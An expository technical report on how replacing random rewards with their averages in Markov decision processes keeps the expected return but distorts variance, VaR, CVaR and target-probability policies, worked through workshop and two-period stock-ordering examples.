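# Replacing random rewards with their averages: effects on the return distribution, on risk measures and on the choice of policy

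## Rewards, returns and the averaging step

In models of repeated decisions, a decision maker acts, the world moves to a new state partly by chance, and a reward follows. The size of the reward often depends on the new state or on further chance. Textbooks, theorems and software commonly replace this random reward with its average, given the current state and the action, a step called reward simplification. This preserves the average total reward over many runs but usually changes the spread of the totals. Someone concerned about bad outcomes can therefore miscalculate the risk and sometimes make a different choice than they would with the original rewards.

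This mathematics is used in inventory control, finance, robotics and reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives.

### A model of repeated choice

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states s, actions a, rewards, and transition probabilities p(s′|s,a). Here p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state contains all the relevant information, so the state and action together determine the transition probabilities and the reward function (Puterman and Chan, 2022, *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*).

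As an example, a workshop has one machine, which is either working or broken each morning. The owner can run a working machine at full speed or at half speed. At full speed, there is a 0.8 chance that the machine survives the day and earns 10, and a 0.2 chance that it breaks, ruins the batch and costs the owner 10. Half speed earns 4 and never breaks the machine. When the machine is broken, the owner can only repair it, which costs 5 and always works.

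A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a set of probabilities over actions if the policy is randomized. "Full speed whenever the machine works, repair whenever it is broken" is a policy. Each run under a policy produces a sequence of rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. It can equal 1 when the number of steps is finite. Throughout this report, higher returns are better. The value function v(s) is the average return of a policy that starts in state s.

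With γ = ½, much steeper discounting than usual but good for round numbers, the full-speed policy is worth 10 from a working machine and 0 from a broken one. The half-speed policy is worth 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8. The first of these figures satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a value into the reward for one step and the discounted value of what follows:

v(working) = 6 + ½ (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 10

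The 6 in that equation is the average takings of a day at full speed, 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10. No such day actually brings in 6. This routine calculation has already replaced the random takings with their average, a step few people would notice.

### Four kinds of reward

When an agent acts, its reward can be uncertain because the next state is unknown or because the reward is random even given the next state. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use these two sources of uncertainty to define four types of reward function. Their term "state-based" is a little misleading, since a state-based reward also depends on the action.

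- A deterministic state-based reward is a fixed number r(s,a). A parking fee is one: the car park and the hours bought settle it, whatever happens afterwards.
- A deterministic transition-based reward is a number r(s,a,s′) that also depends on the next state. A shop's takings are like this. Opening stock plus deliveries minus closing stock gives the number of items sold, so the takings are certain once the closing stock is known, and uncertain before.
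- A stochastic state-based reward has a probability distribution that depends on s and a alone. Buying a scratch card fits.
- A stochastic transition-based reward has a distribution that depends on s, a and s′. A taxi driver's income from a trip depends on the destination, which sets the fare, and then on the tip.

In the workshop, running at half speed gives the first kind of reward and running at full speed gives the second. Ma and Yu see a mismatch between theory and practice, because many methods require the first kind while many practical problems have one of the others. People usually deal with this mismatch by simplifying the reward.

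### The simplification and its three averages

For a deterministic transition-based reward, the simplified reward is

r′(s,a) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) r(s,a,s′)

that is, each possible reward weighted by the chance of the transition that produces it. Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, had already examined this formula in an earlier paper. When the reward is still random after the transition, an inner sum over the possible amounts j comes first:

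r′(s,a) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) Σⱼ j P(R = j | s,a,s′)

Both equal the conditional expectation E[R | s,a]. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes it as an integral over the distribution of the immediate reward at (s,a), without reference to the next state.

The second formula contains two averages, and a third is often added later. The literature tends not to distinguish them, so we take them one at a time, using the taxi example. Suppose the fare is 10 or 30, depending on the destination, and the tip is 0 or 4, with equal chances in both cases. A trip then pays 10, 14, 30 or 34.

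Averaging over noise given the next state removes the tip and leaves 12 for a short trip and 32 for a long one. Some textbooks build this averaging into the definition of the model. For example, *Decision Processes* defines R(s,a,s′) as the expected immediate reward for a transition, so that function already leaves out the tips.

Averaging over the next state replaces 12 and 32 with 22. This is the average in the first formula above, and the one usually meant in discussions of transition-based rewards.

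Averaging over the actions of a randomized policy goes one step further. If the driver tosses a coin each morning between passengers, worth 22 on average, and a parcel round that pays exactly 18, the state now carries a single reward of 20:

r_π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) r′(s,a)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a. This tends to happen when a policy is held fixed for evaluation. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that any policy, deterministic or probabilistic, turns an MDP into a Markov reward process, a chain of states with one reward attached to each. For a deterministic policy the conversion costs nothing beyond the earlier averages. For a randomized one it also hides the difference between the coin's two outcomes, and Ma and Yu treat this as a separate case for that reason. "Reward simplification" below means the first two averages,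 taken given both state and action.

### Why the expected return does not change

Let G′ be the simplified return, computed on the same run of states and actions but with r′(Sₜ,Aₜ) in place of each actual reward Rₜ. The result follows in three lines from the law of total expectation, by which the average of conditional averages is the overall average.

E[Rₜ | Sₜ, Aₜ] = r′(Sₜ,Aₜ), by definition.

E[Rₜ] = E[ E[Rₜ | Sₜ, Aₜ] ] = E[r′(Sₜ,Aₜ)].

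E[G] = Σₜ γᵗ E[Rₜ] = Σₜ γᵗ E[r′(Sₜ,Aₜ)] = E[G′].

The last line swaps an infinite sum with an expectation, which is valid when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The rewards at different steps don't need to be independent. The argument holds for every policy, so replacing random rewards with their averages doesn't change how policies rank by expected return or which one ranks highest.

The argument works because expectation is linear. A square, a quantile or an exponential of the return is not a linear function of the rewards, so the third line does not apply to them.

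### Where the step came from and where it enters now

Ronald Howard's 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* attached a reward rᵢⱼ to each move from state i to state j, then worked with the expected immediate reward, qᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ. Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, extended the idea to processes that wait in a state for a random length of time. A state's "earning rate" is its average transition reward divided by the mean stay, plus whatever the state yields per unit time while the process waits. In the paper's inventory example, the ordering cost arises only when the last item sells, but the formula spreads it over the average time between sales. This averaging gives the exact long-run average cost, which is what Howard wanted, and leads to the Wilson formula for how much to order.

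Howard dropped the averaging when the purpose changed. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, maximized a "certain equivalent", the guaranteed sum that a decision maker with a constant attitude to risk finds as good as the gamble. In the recursion, which *Paper Note: Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024) sets out, the utility of state i with n + 1 periods to go is

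uᵢ(n+1) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ exp(β rᵢⱼ) uⱼ(n)

in the notation for risk attitude that appears below. Each transition reward sits inside its own exponential, and the sum over next states comes afterwards. Putting qᵢ there instead would give a different answer.

Textbooks have mostly kept the 1960 form, some with clearer warnings than others. Puterman and Chan give the averaging formula expressly for criteria based on expected rewards. Gallager, in LibreTexts' *Markov Chains with Rewards*, averages transition rewards in a footnote, then sets them aside as too much detail for a first treatment. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) begins with random rewards and remarks that their means are often sufficient, which is reasonable as long as readers don't assume it holds in every case.

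The step also enters where nobody writes it down. Q-learning, one of the basic methods of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return that follows each action. After every step the program moves the estimate a little towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Many small moves average out, and the estimates settle where

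Q(s,a) = r′(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

Q-learning in effect uses the simplified reward, although no line of the program computes it. In the workshop example, it would settle on 10 for full speed and 9 for half speed, which are correct averages but don't show the ruined batches. Ma and Yu conclude that applying Q-learning directly to transition-based rewards implies the simplification, and that a risk measure calculated from the learned values has the same error.

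Regression does the same thing by another route. Someone who trains a reward predictor f(s,a) usually minimizes its squared error, and for any state and action

E[(R − f)² | s,a] = Var(R | s,a) + (r′(s,a) − f)²

The first term does not depend on the prediction, so the best possible predictor outputs r′(s,a). More data will not restore the variation. Ma and Yu consider a robot that moves about a restricted area and learns its reward from the current state and action alone. Any objective that involves the whole distribution of its total reward is then calculated incorrectly.

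Finally, theory papers often assume a fixed reward r(s,a), even when they are about risk. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) takes the reward to be a bounded function of state and action. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) also assumes fixed rewards, and says so explicitly. Theorems proved this way are valid for fixed rewards, but a problem arises when someone with random rewards, like the workshop's takings, averages them to make a theorem apply. Other recent work keeps the reward random from the first definition. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026), for example, defines the reward as a function of the state, the action and an explicit random argument.

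### Measures of risk

A risk measure turns the distribution of the return into one number for comparing policies. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes it loosely as anything that captures features of a distribution, typically beyond its mean. Most of the common ones are law-invariant, meaning they assign the same number to any two returns with the same distribution.

Variance is the average squared distance of the return from its mean. It is usually used together with the mean, because a guaranteed loss has zero variance and would look ideal by variance alone. Variance can change considerably even when the mean does not. In an eight-stage assignment problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026), the average return from risk-neutral learning was 2.449 with deterministic rewards and 2.452 with all-or-nothing random ones. The standard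 deviation, which is the square root of the variance, was 0.608 with deterministic rewards and 0.882 with random ones.

Value-at-Risk (VaR) at level α is a quantile, the lowest value x such that the return is at most x with probability at least α. The paired problem is to find the probability of reaching a fixed threshold. Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it depends on how bad those outcomes are as well as on the cutoff where they begin.

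Entropic risk is Howard and Matheson's certain equivalent, the guaranteed sum that someone with exponential utility would accept in exchange for a gamble. The parameter β is negative for risk aversion and positive for risk seeking, and the measure approaches the mean as β approaches 0.

The formulas are below, with their values for a single day at full speed in the workshop. In this case, G is that day's takings.

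| Measure | Formula | Actual reward | Simplified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[G] | 6 | 6 |
| Variance | E[(G − E[G])²] | 64 | 0 |
| VaR, α = 0.25 | inf{x : P(G ≤ x) ≥ α} | 10 | 6 |
| Probability of reaching 8 | P(G ≥ 8) | 0.8 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(G) du | −6 | 6 |
| Entropic risk, β = −0.1 | (1/β) ln E[exp(βG)] | about 1.8 | 6 |

Half speed always yields 4. An owner who uses CVaR or entropic risk at these levels should therefore choose half speed under the actual rewards, but would choose full speed under the averaged ones.

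Papers use different conventions for risk measures, and these are easy to confuse. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) defines CVaR so that level 0 is the worst case and level 1 is the mean. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines level 0 as the mean and level 1 as the worst case. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) first defines its measures so that lower is better, then flips the sign. In this report, higher returns are better, CVaR always refers to the low tail, and a smaller α means a more cautious decision maker.

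One more distinction concerns when the measure applies. Static risk applies a measure ρ once, to the whole return: ρ(G). Nested risk applies it at every step, to the reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

V(s) = ρ(R + γV(S′))

where S′ is the random next state. With a fixed reward r(s,a), the reward simply adds to the result for any measure in which a guaranteed extra sum raises the score by that sum, as VaR, CVaR and entropic risk all do. Only the luck in the next state's value is then left for ρ to act on. A transition-based reward has to stay inside.

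Nested risk is easier to compute, because a program can work backwards from the last step as it would for the mean. However, Marthe and colleagues note that it is not law-invariant. For example, if two fair coins are tossed one after the other and each pays 0 or 1, without discounting, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Static CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average of the worst half of this distribution, which is 0.5. Nested CVaR is 0, because it uses the worst half of each toss separately. If both coins are tossed in a single step, the total has the same distribution, but nested CVaR is 0.5.

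## An exact calculation: two periods of stock ordering

The workshop calculation covered a single day. Over two periods, the same chance event determines both today's takings and tomorrow's starting position, and averaging the takings removes the link between them. A two-period problem can still be small enough to list every outcome. In their 2016 paper, Ma and Yu work through one about ordering stock, based on a model in Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook.

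### The problem and its two sets of rewards

A shop sells one product and has room for two units. At the start of each period the owner checks the stock and places an order, which arrives at once. Customers then ask for 0, 1 or 2 units, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. If the shop runs out, they buy elsewhere. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, 2019) states this assumption explicitly. Each sale brings in 8. Placing an order costs 4, plus 2 for each unit, so one unit costs 6 and two units cost 8. The shop starts empty and trades for two periods without discounting, and any unit left at the end is worth 1.

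The state s is the stock before ordering, the action a is the size of the order, and s′ is the stock at the end of the period. The number of units sold is s + a − s′, so the reward is

r(s,a,s′) = 8(s + a − s′) − (cost of the order)

The table gives this transition-based reward for every case, with the probability of each closing stock in brackets. The last column is the simplified reward r′(s,a), the average across the row.

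| Stock | Order | Ends with 0 | Ends with 1 | Ends with 2 | r′(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (1) | – | – | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 (¾) | −6 (¼) | – | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 (¼) | 0 (½) | −8 (¼) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 (¾) | 0 (¼) | – | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 (¼) | 2 (½) | −6 (¼) | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 (¼) | 8 (½) | 0 (¼) | 8 |

Three of the six rows contain a possible loss, but the last column has no negative numbers. An owner who saw only that column would conclude that the shop cannot lose money.

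For the average total, the last column is enough. In the second period, an empty shop does best to order two units. They bring in 0 on average, and on average one unit is left over, for a value of 1. A shop with one unit should order nothing, which is worth 6 + ¼ = 6.25. A shop with two units has no room to order and is worth 8 + 1 = 9. In the first period, ordering two units is therefore worth

0 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 6.25 + ¼ × 9 = 5.625

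compared with 2.3125 for ordering one unit and 1 for ordering none. The best policy for the average is to order two units when the shop is empty and nothing otherwise. The true rewards lead to the same policy and the same 5.625, as the proof in the previous section requires. Ma and Yu print 6.5625 for this mean, but their own parameters give 5.625. Ma repeats the 6.5625 in a version that also charges 1 for each unit in stock at the start of a period, a fee that would bring the mean down to 4.625.

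### One policy, two distributions

Under this policy, the demand in the two periods settles everything, so there are only nine possible runs.

| Demand, period 1 | Demand, period 2 | Probability | True total | Simplified total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/16 | −6 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 2/16 | 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 2 | 1/16 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 2/16 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 4/16 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/16 | 8 | 6 |
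| 2 | 0 | 1/16 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/16 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/16 | 16 | 0 |

The first and last rows are surprising. If no customer comes in either period, the shop pays 8 for stock and keeps two units worth 1 each, so it ends at −6. This is its lowest actual total, but the same run has the highest total in the simplified model. If customers buy two units in each period, the shop makes 16, its best result, but the simplified total is 0, the lowest possible.

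The reason is in the first period. The simplified model records 0 for the opening order whatever happens next. When nothing sells, the shop enters the second period with two units on the shelf, and the simplified reward for that state is 8 because the stock is already there. The simplified total leaves out the 8 that the owner paid for it. When everything sells, the model leaves out the 8 earned and records only an empty shelf. The two models have the same mean, but across the nine runs their totals have a correlation of about −0.67, so runs that are good in one model tend to be bad in the other.

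Most risk measures ignore which run produced which total and use only the distribution. Here are both distributions, in sixteenths.

| Total | −6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Simplified | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both rows have a mean of 90/16 = 5.625. The variance is 25.23 for the true totals and 8.73 for the simplified ones, so averaging removes about two thirds of it. The next section gives the general formula for the missing part. CVaR at level 1/8, the average of the worst two sixteenths, rises from a loss of (−6 + 1)/2 = −2.5 for the true totals to a small gain of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for the simplified ones. The entropic risk with β = −0.1 also rises, from about 4.29 to 5.17.

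By some measures, the simplified model makes the shop look riskier. The true median, which is VaR at level ½, is 8, but the simplified model gives 6. The true chance of making at least 8 is 10/16, compared with 4/16 in the simplified model. Both models give a 3/16 chance of making at least 9, but the true total reaches 9 when the shop sells out in the first period, while the simplified total reaches 9 when the shop sells nothing in that period.

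### Choosing orders to reach a target

So far the policy has stayed fixed. Now suppose the owner needs a certain total, perhaps to pay a bill, and wants the policy most likely to reach it. Ordinary dynamic programming adds up rewards step by step, but the chance of reaching a target is not a sum of contributions from each step.

Xu and Mannor's *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* avoids this problem by changing the state and the reward. The new state is a pair (s,c), where c is the original reward collected so far. In the new problem, the decision maker is rewarded only at the end, receiving 1 if c has reached the target and 0 otherwise. The average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so maximizing the average final reward also maximizes the probability of reaching the target. A program can then work backwards from the last period as usual. Ma and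 Yu call the result an augmented-state 0-1 MDP. *R2L* (2025) and Xia and Pan's *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) store the amount still needed instead of the amount collected, which carries the same information once the target is fixed.

Xu and Mannor give a small example of why c has to be in the state. The first step gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second step, the decision maker can take a certain 0 or gamble on +1 or −2 with equal probability. The target is a total of at least 0. Always taking the 0 and always gambling each succeed with probability 0.5, but taking the 0 after +1 and gambling after −1 succeeds with probability 0.75.

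Replacing the rewards with their averages gives a misleading result in the same example. The reward from the first step becomes a fixed 0 and the reward from the gamble becomes a fixed −0.5, so the certain option appears to reach the target every time. Someone who trusted that calculation would always choose the certain option and expect a success rate of 1, but the actual rate would be 0.5.

So the method protects against the simplification only if c grows by the actual reward. Ma and Yu point this out. It is easy to miss because the method already seems to track the whole distribution. Xia and Pan write their update with a fixed reward r(s,a) and mention r(s,a,s′) only as a possible generalization. A shopkeeper who averaged the takings to fit their formula would get the wrong running total, because c would add up average takings instead of actual ones.

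A second problem with the original formula is that Xu and Mannor allow random rewards but multiply the probability of the next state by the probability of the reward, which treats the two as independent once the state and action are known. In the shop they are dependent, because a high reward means an empty shelf. Drawing them separately would preserve the distribution of each period's reward but give the best-average policy a variance of 62.73, about two and a half times the true 25.23. Ma and Yu avoid this by tying each change in c to the transition that caused it.

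#### A target of 9

After an opening order of two units, the second period begins in one of three situations. Working with the true rewards:

- Nothing sold (probability ¼). The shop has two units and c = −8. Even selling both only brings the total to 8, so the chance of success is 0.
- One unit sold (probability ½). The shop has one unit and c = 0. Ordering nothing gives at most 8. Ordering one more unit gives 10 if two customers come, so the chance is ¼.
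- Both units sold (probability ¼). The shop is empty and c = 8. Ordering either one or two units brings the total to 9 or more if customers ask for at least one unit, so the chance is ¾. Ordering nothing leaves it stuck at 8.

The overall chance is ½ × ¼ + ¼ × ¾ = 0.3125, and no other opening order does better. (Some of the second-period states that Ma and Yu list for this policy cannot arise from their parameters, but their probability is correct.)

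In the simplified model, c is 0 in all three situations. A shop with two units gets 8 plus the value of its leftover stock. This total reaches 9 unless both units sell, so the chance of reaching 9 is ¾. A shop with one unit can reach 7 at most, and an empty shop can reach 2. The best chance overall is ¼ × ¾ = 0.1875, and all of it comes from the situation where the true chance is 0.

Ma and Yu compare only these two probabilities, 0.3125 and 0.1875. They do not examine what happens to an owner who follows the simplified model's policy in the real shop, which matters more in practice. That policy orders two units at the start. After that, if the shelf is full, no order is possible. In the other two situations, the target is out of reach in the simplified model, so every order scores 0 and the policy has no basis for choosing among them.

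The result then depends on how the owner or the software breaks ties. Ordering one unit in both situations happens to be optimal and reaches the target with probability 0.3125. Many programs would instead order nothing, because action 0 comes first in the list. That policy has probability 0 of reaching the target, although the owner expects to reach it about one time in five.

#### A target of 7.5

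The highest true probability of a total of at least 7.5 is 0.6875, while the simplified model gives 0.25. The difference, 0.4375, is the largest that Ma and Yu quote for the two-period problem, and they warn that it may affect a risk-sensitive decision.

With this target, though, ordering nothing in the second period is right. If both units sold in the first period, the owner already has 8 and should stop. If one sold, the remaining unit brings the total to 8 with probability ¾, compared with ¼ if the owner orders another. The simplified model again has ties in these two situations, and an owner who breaks them by ordering nothing reaches the target with the highest possible probability, 0.6875, even though the model's estimate of that probability is far too low.

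### Wrong figures and wrong decisions

The size of the error in a risk figure is a poor guide to the harm done by acting on it. The error in the probability is 0.125 for a target of 9 and 0.4375 for a target of 7.5, yet ordering nothing is worthless for the first target and optimal for the second.

Ties are a rather weak kind of mistake, because the owner can still choose correctly by luck. The problem is small enough to search for mistakes that luck cannot fix. There are only 15 distinct plans, each consisting of an opening order and an order for every stock level that can follow it. Checking them all gives the following results for four targets. A range means that the result depends on how the owner breaks ties.

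| Target | Chance predicted by the simplified model | True chance with its policy | Best true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.625 to 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 to 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| 9 | 0.1875 | 0 to 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

With a target of 2, the simplified model leads to a clearly worse policy. The best plan is to order one unit and then stop ordering. The unit sells in the first period with probability ¾, for a profit of 2, and if it doesn't, it has another ¾ chance in the second, so the chance of reaching the target is 0.9375. The simplified model replaces the first-period result of ordering one unit with its average, 0, and so leaves out the ¾ chance of earning exactly the target. It favours opening with two units instead, and the true chance of success is then at most 0.6875, however later ties are broken. The same mistake occurs with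 a price of 9 and a target of 3, where the best true chance is again 0.9375 and the simplified model's policy again achieves 0.6875.

The simplified model can also give the correct value but the wrong decision. Xia and Pan prove that VaR at level α is above λ exactly when the chance of a total of λ or less is below α, so a list of the best chances for every target also gives the best possible VaR. At level ¼, the best VaR is 2 in both the shop and the simplified model. In the shop, it comes from ordering one unit and stopping. In the simplified model, it comes from ordering two units at the start, a policy whose true VaR is 1. Comparing only the best values would not reveal this error.

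The reversal is starker for CVaR at level 1/8. Under the true rewards, the best policy is never to order, which guarantees a total of 0. Every other plan has a negative CVaR. In the simplified model, never ordering also scores 0, but the policy with the best average scores 0.5, and no plan scores higher. An owner who maximized CVaR in the simplified model would therefore stock up, with a true CVaR of −2.5.

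These exact results prove that the simplification can lead to a worse decision even in a very small problem, but they give little indication of how often it does. Ma and Yu chose the shop because its takings depend on the closing stock, and a problem in which chance affects rewards less would show smaller differences. The ties also arise partly because the horizon is short. With only a few possible totals, a high target quickly becomes unreachable in the simplified model, and all orders then look equally good. More periods would allow more totals and probably fewer exact ties, although the distributions can still differ, as they do in the 500-period version that Ma and Yu also estimate.

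The example also gives no bound on the error from averaging. For comparison, Xu and Mannor round rewards to a grid to keep the number of states manageable, and prove that the policy they find is at least as likely to reach the target as any other policy is to reach a slightly higher target. A fine enough grid makes the gap between the two targets as small as desired. Averaging has no grid to refine, and Ma and Yu leave a bound on its error to future work.

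## Proofs about the spread of the return

In the shop example, averaging the takings cut the variance of the total from 25.23 to 8.73. But averaging can also increase the variance, so the variance computed with averaged rewards is not a safe lower limit on the true variance. For any fixed policy, an exact formula gives the change in variance, and its sign depends on how random variation in the current reward relates to the next state.

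### The return as a sum of surprises

Call the difference between an actual reward and its average a surprise:

εₜ = Rₜ − r′(Sₜ,Aₜ)

The difference between the two returns is then the discounted sum of the surprises along the run:

G − G′ = ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …

Each surprise has mean zero given the current state and action. By the Markov property, its mean is still zero given everything that happened earlier, including all the earlier rewards. Surprises at different steps are therefore uncorrelated. Someone who has watched the run up to step u already knows the value of every earlier surprise εₜ and expects εᵤ to be zero, so the product εₜεᵤ averages zero. The cross terms drop out, which leaves

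Var(G − G′) = Σₜ γ²ᵗ E[Var(Rₜ | Sₜ,Aₜ)]

In the shop, under the policy with the best average, this comes to 32 for the first period and 22 for the second, or 54 altogether. That is more than the variance of either total. The two returns have to fit together as

Var(G) = Var(G′) + Var(G − G′) + 2 Cov(G′, G − G′)

Without the last term, the variance would be 8.73 + 54 = 62.73, the same figure we got by drawing the takings and the closing stock separately. The actual variance is 37.5 lower because the covariance is −18.75. Surprises are unrelated to later surprises, but they can be closely related to later averages, as when high sales one day leave the shelf empty.

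### A recursion for the variance

Let σ²(s) be the variance of the return from state s. The return is R + γG₁, where G₁ is the return from the next state onwards. The law of total variance splits any variance into the variance of a conditional mean and the mean of a conditional variance. Conditioning on both R and S′ gives

σ²(s) = Var(R + γv(S′) | s) + γ² E[σ²(S′) | s]

The reward can be random, transition-based or both. The only requirement is that R carries no further information about the future once S′ is known.

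Sobel published a formula for fixed rewards in 1982, which Ma and Yu restate. A fixed reward only adds a constant, so it vanishes from the first term:

σ′²(s) = γ² Var(v(S′) | s) + γ² E[σ′²(S′) | s]

Under a deterministic policy, this equals the variance of the simplified return. Both recursions use the same value function v because the two returns have the same mean.

Ma and Yu (2019), in *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping*, say that the variance formula works for deterministic rewards only, and they enlarge the state space to get around this. For the variance alone, that detour is unnecessary. Satia (1978), in *Mean Variance Optimality Criteria for Discounted Markov Decision Process*, already considered variability both from the rewards within a period and from the transitions. Sladký (2017), in *Second Order Optimality in Markov Decision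 Chains*, attaches a reward rᵢⱼ to each move and derives the variance directly. With a constant discount factor, the result is

σ² = (I − γ²P)⁻¹ { r⁽²⁾ + 2γ(P∘R)v } − v²

Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, R is the matrix of rewards rᵢⱼ, r⁽²⁾ lists the average squared reward in each state, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The term with P∘R pairs each reward with the value of the next state it came with. If the reward is the same for every next state, the expression in braces simplifies to r(2v − r), which doesn't depend on this pairing.

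The same recursion also follows from forecasting errors. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, use the temporal-difference error

δ = R + γv(S′) − v(S)

which is the amount by which one step changes the forecast of the return. The gap between a return and its mean is the discounted sum of these errors. They are uncorrelated too, so σ²(s) = E[δ² + γ²σ²(S′) | s]. A program can learn the variance as if it were an ordinary value, with δ² in place of the reward. If someone feeds it r′ instead of R, it will learn σ′² just as smoothly.

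Another approach is to learn the average squared return M(s) and subtract v(s)². *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) uses the recursion

M(s) = E[R² + 2γR v(S′) + γ²M(S′) | s]

and proves how many observed transitions are enough. The main term in its bound grows with the fifth power of 1/(1−γ) for the mean and variance together, compared with the third power for the mean alone. Subtraction also has a practical weakness. When the estimate of M lagged behind the estimate of v in one of the experiments by Sherstan and colleagues, the estimated variance went well below zero.

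### The variance lost at each step

For a deterministic policy, subtracting Sobel's recursion from the general one gives the variance that the simplification removes, d(s) = σ²(s) − σ′²(s). The terms γ²Var(v(S′)) cancel, and what remains is

d(s) = ℓ(s) + γ² E[d(S′) | s], where ℓ(s) = Var(R | s) + 2γ Cov(R, v(S′) | s)

In matrix form, d = (I − γ²P)⁻¹ ℓ. The inverse equals the series I + γ²P + γ⁴P² + …, so the loss ℓ counts again at every later visit, with a weight that is multiplied by γ² at each step.

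The workshop is a case where the covariance makes things worse. At full speed, takings of 10 come with a machine worth 10 the next morning, and takings of −10 come with a broken one worth 0. The variance of the takings is 64 and their covariance with the next value is 32. With γ = ½, the loss is therefore 64 + 32 = 96. A repair has a fixed cost and a certain result, so ℓ is 0 there. This leaves two equations:

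d(working) = 96 + ¼ [0.8 d(working) + 0.2 d(broken)]

d(broken) = ¼ d(working)

They give d(working) ≈ 121.9. Starting from a working machine, the true variance is about 127.0, but the simplified variance is 5.1, too small by a factor of 25. The ruined batch and the repair bill occur together, and the simplified model includes only the repair bill.

In the shop the covariance has the opposite sign. After the opening order, takings of 8, 0 and −8 lead to states worth 1, 6.25 and 9. The variance of the takings is 32 and twice their covariance with the next state's value is −32, so the variance lost in the first period is 32 − 32 = 0. The loss is zero because the takings plus the next value (9, 6.25 or 1) have the same distribution as the next value alone (1, 6.25 or 9).

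In the second period, an unsold unit is worth only 1, so a sale brings in 8 and gives up very little. The loss is 24 if the shop starts the period with no units or two, and 9 if it starts with one. The average is

¼ × 24 + ½ × 9 + ¼ × 24 = 16.5

which is the whole difference between 25.23 and 8.73.

A shop that closes after two periods exaggerates how much of the variance is lost when rewards are replaced with their averages. Sladký also gives a formula for the variance per period of an undiscounted process that never ends. It replaces v with a relative value w(s), the extra reward expected from starting in state s rather than in a reference state. If the shop repeats the same policy for ever, the relative values of holding 0, 1 and 2 units are 0, 3.2 and 8. The loss is then 0 when the shop holds no units or two, and 2.4 when it holds one, which happens 40% of the time. The average loss is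 0.96 per period out of a true variance of 6.62, or about a seventh, compared with two thirds over two periods.

For a randomized policy, the variance and covariance in ℓ must be taken given both state and action, then averaged over the actions. Merging the actions into a single reward for the state, as Ma and Yu do in the simplified version of their 2019 example, can remove more variance than averaging the reward for each action separately. For the taxi driver who tosses a coin to choose between passengers and parcels, the variance of a single payment is 56. Averaging the reward for each action removes 52, and merging the two actions removes the remaining 4.

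### Noise unrelated to the next state

The direction of the error is certain in one important case. Suppose that, given the state and action, the reward is independent of the next state, as with a scratch card. Suppose also that the policy looks only at the state. The path, meaning the full sequence of states and actions, then contains no information about the luck in any reward:

E[Rₜ | path] = r′(Sₜ,Aₜ)

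Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up gives

E[G | path] = G′

So G is G′ plus noise, and the noise has mean zero whatever value G′ takes. Economists call such a G a mean-preserving spread of G′. Jensen's inequality gives E[φ(G)] ≥ E[φ(G′)] for every convex (upward-curving) function φ. Squared distance from the mean is convex, so the variance of G′ cannot be larger than the variance of G. The formula for ℓ gives the same result, since the covariance is zero and only Var(R) remains.

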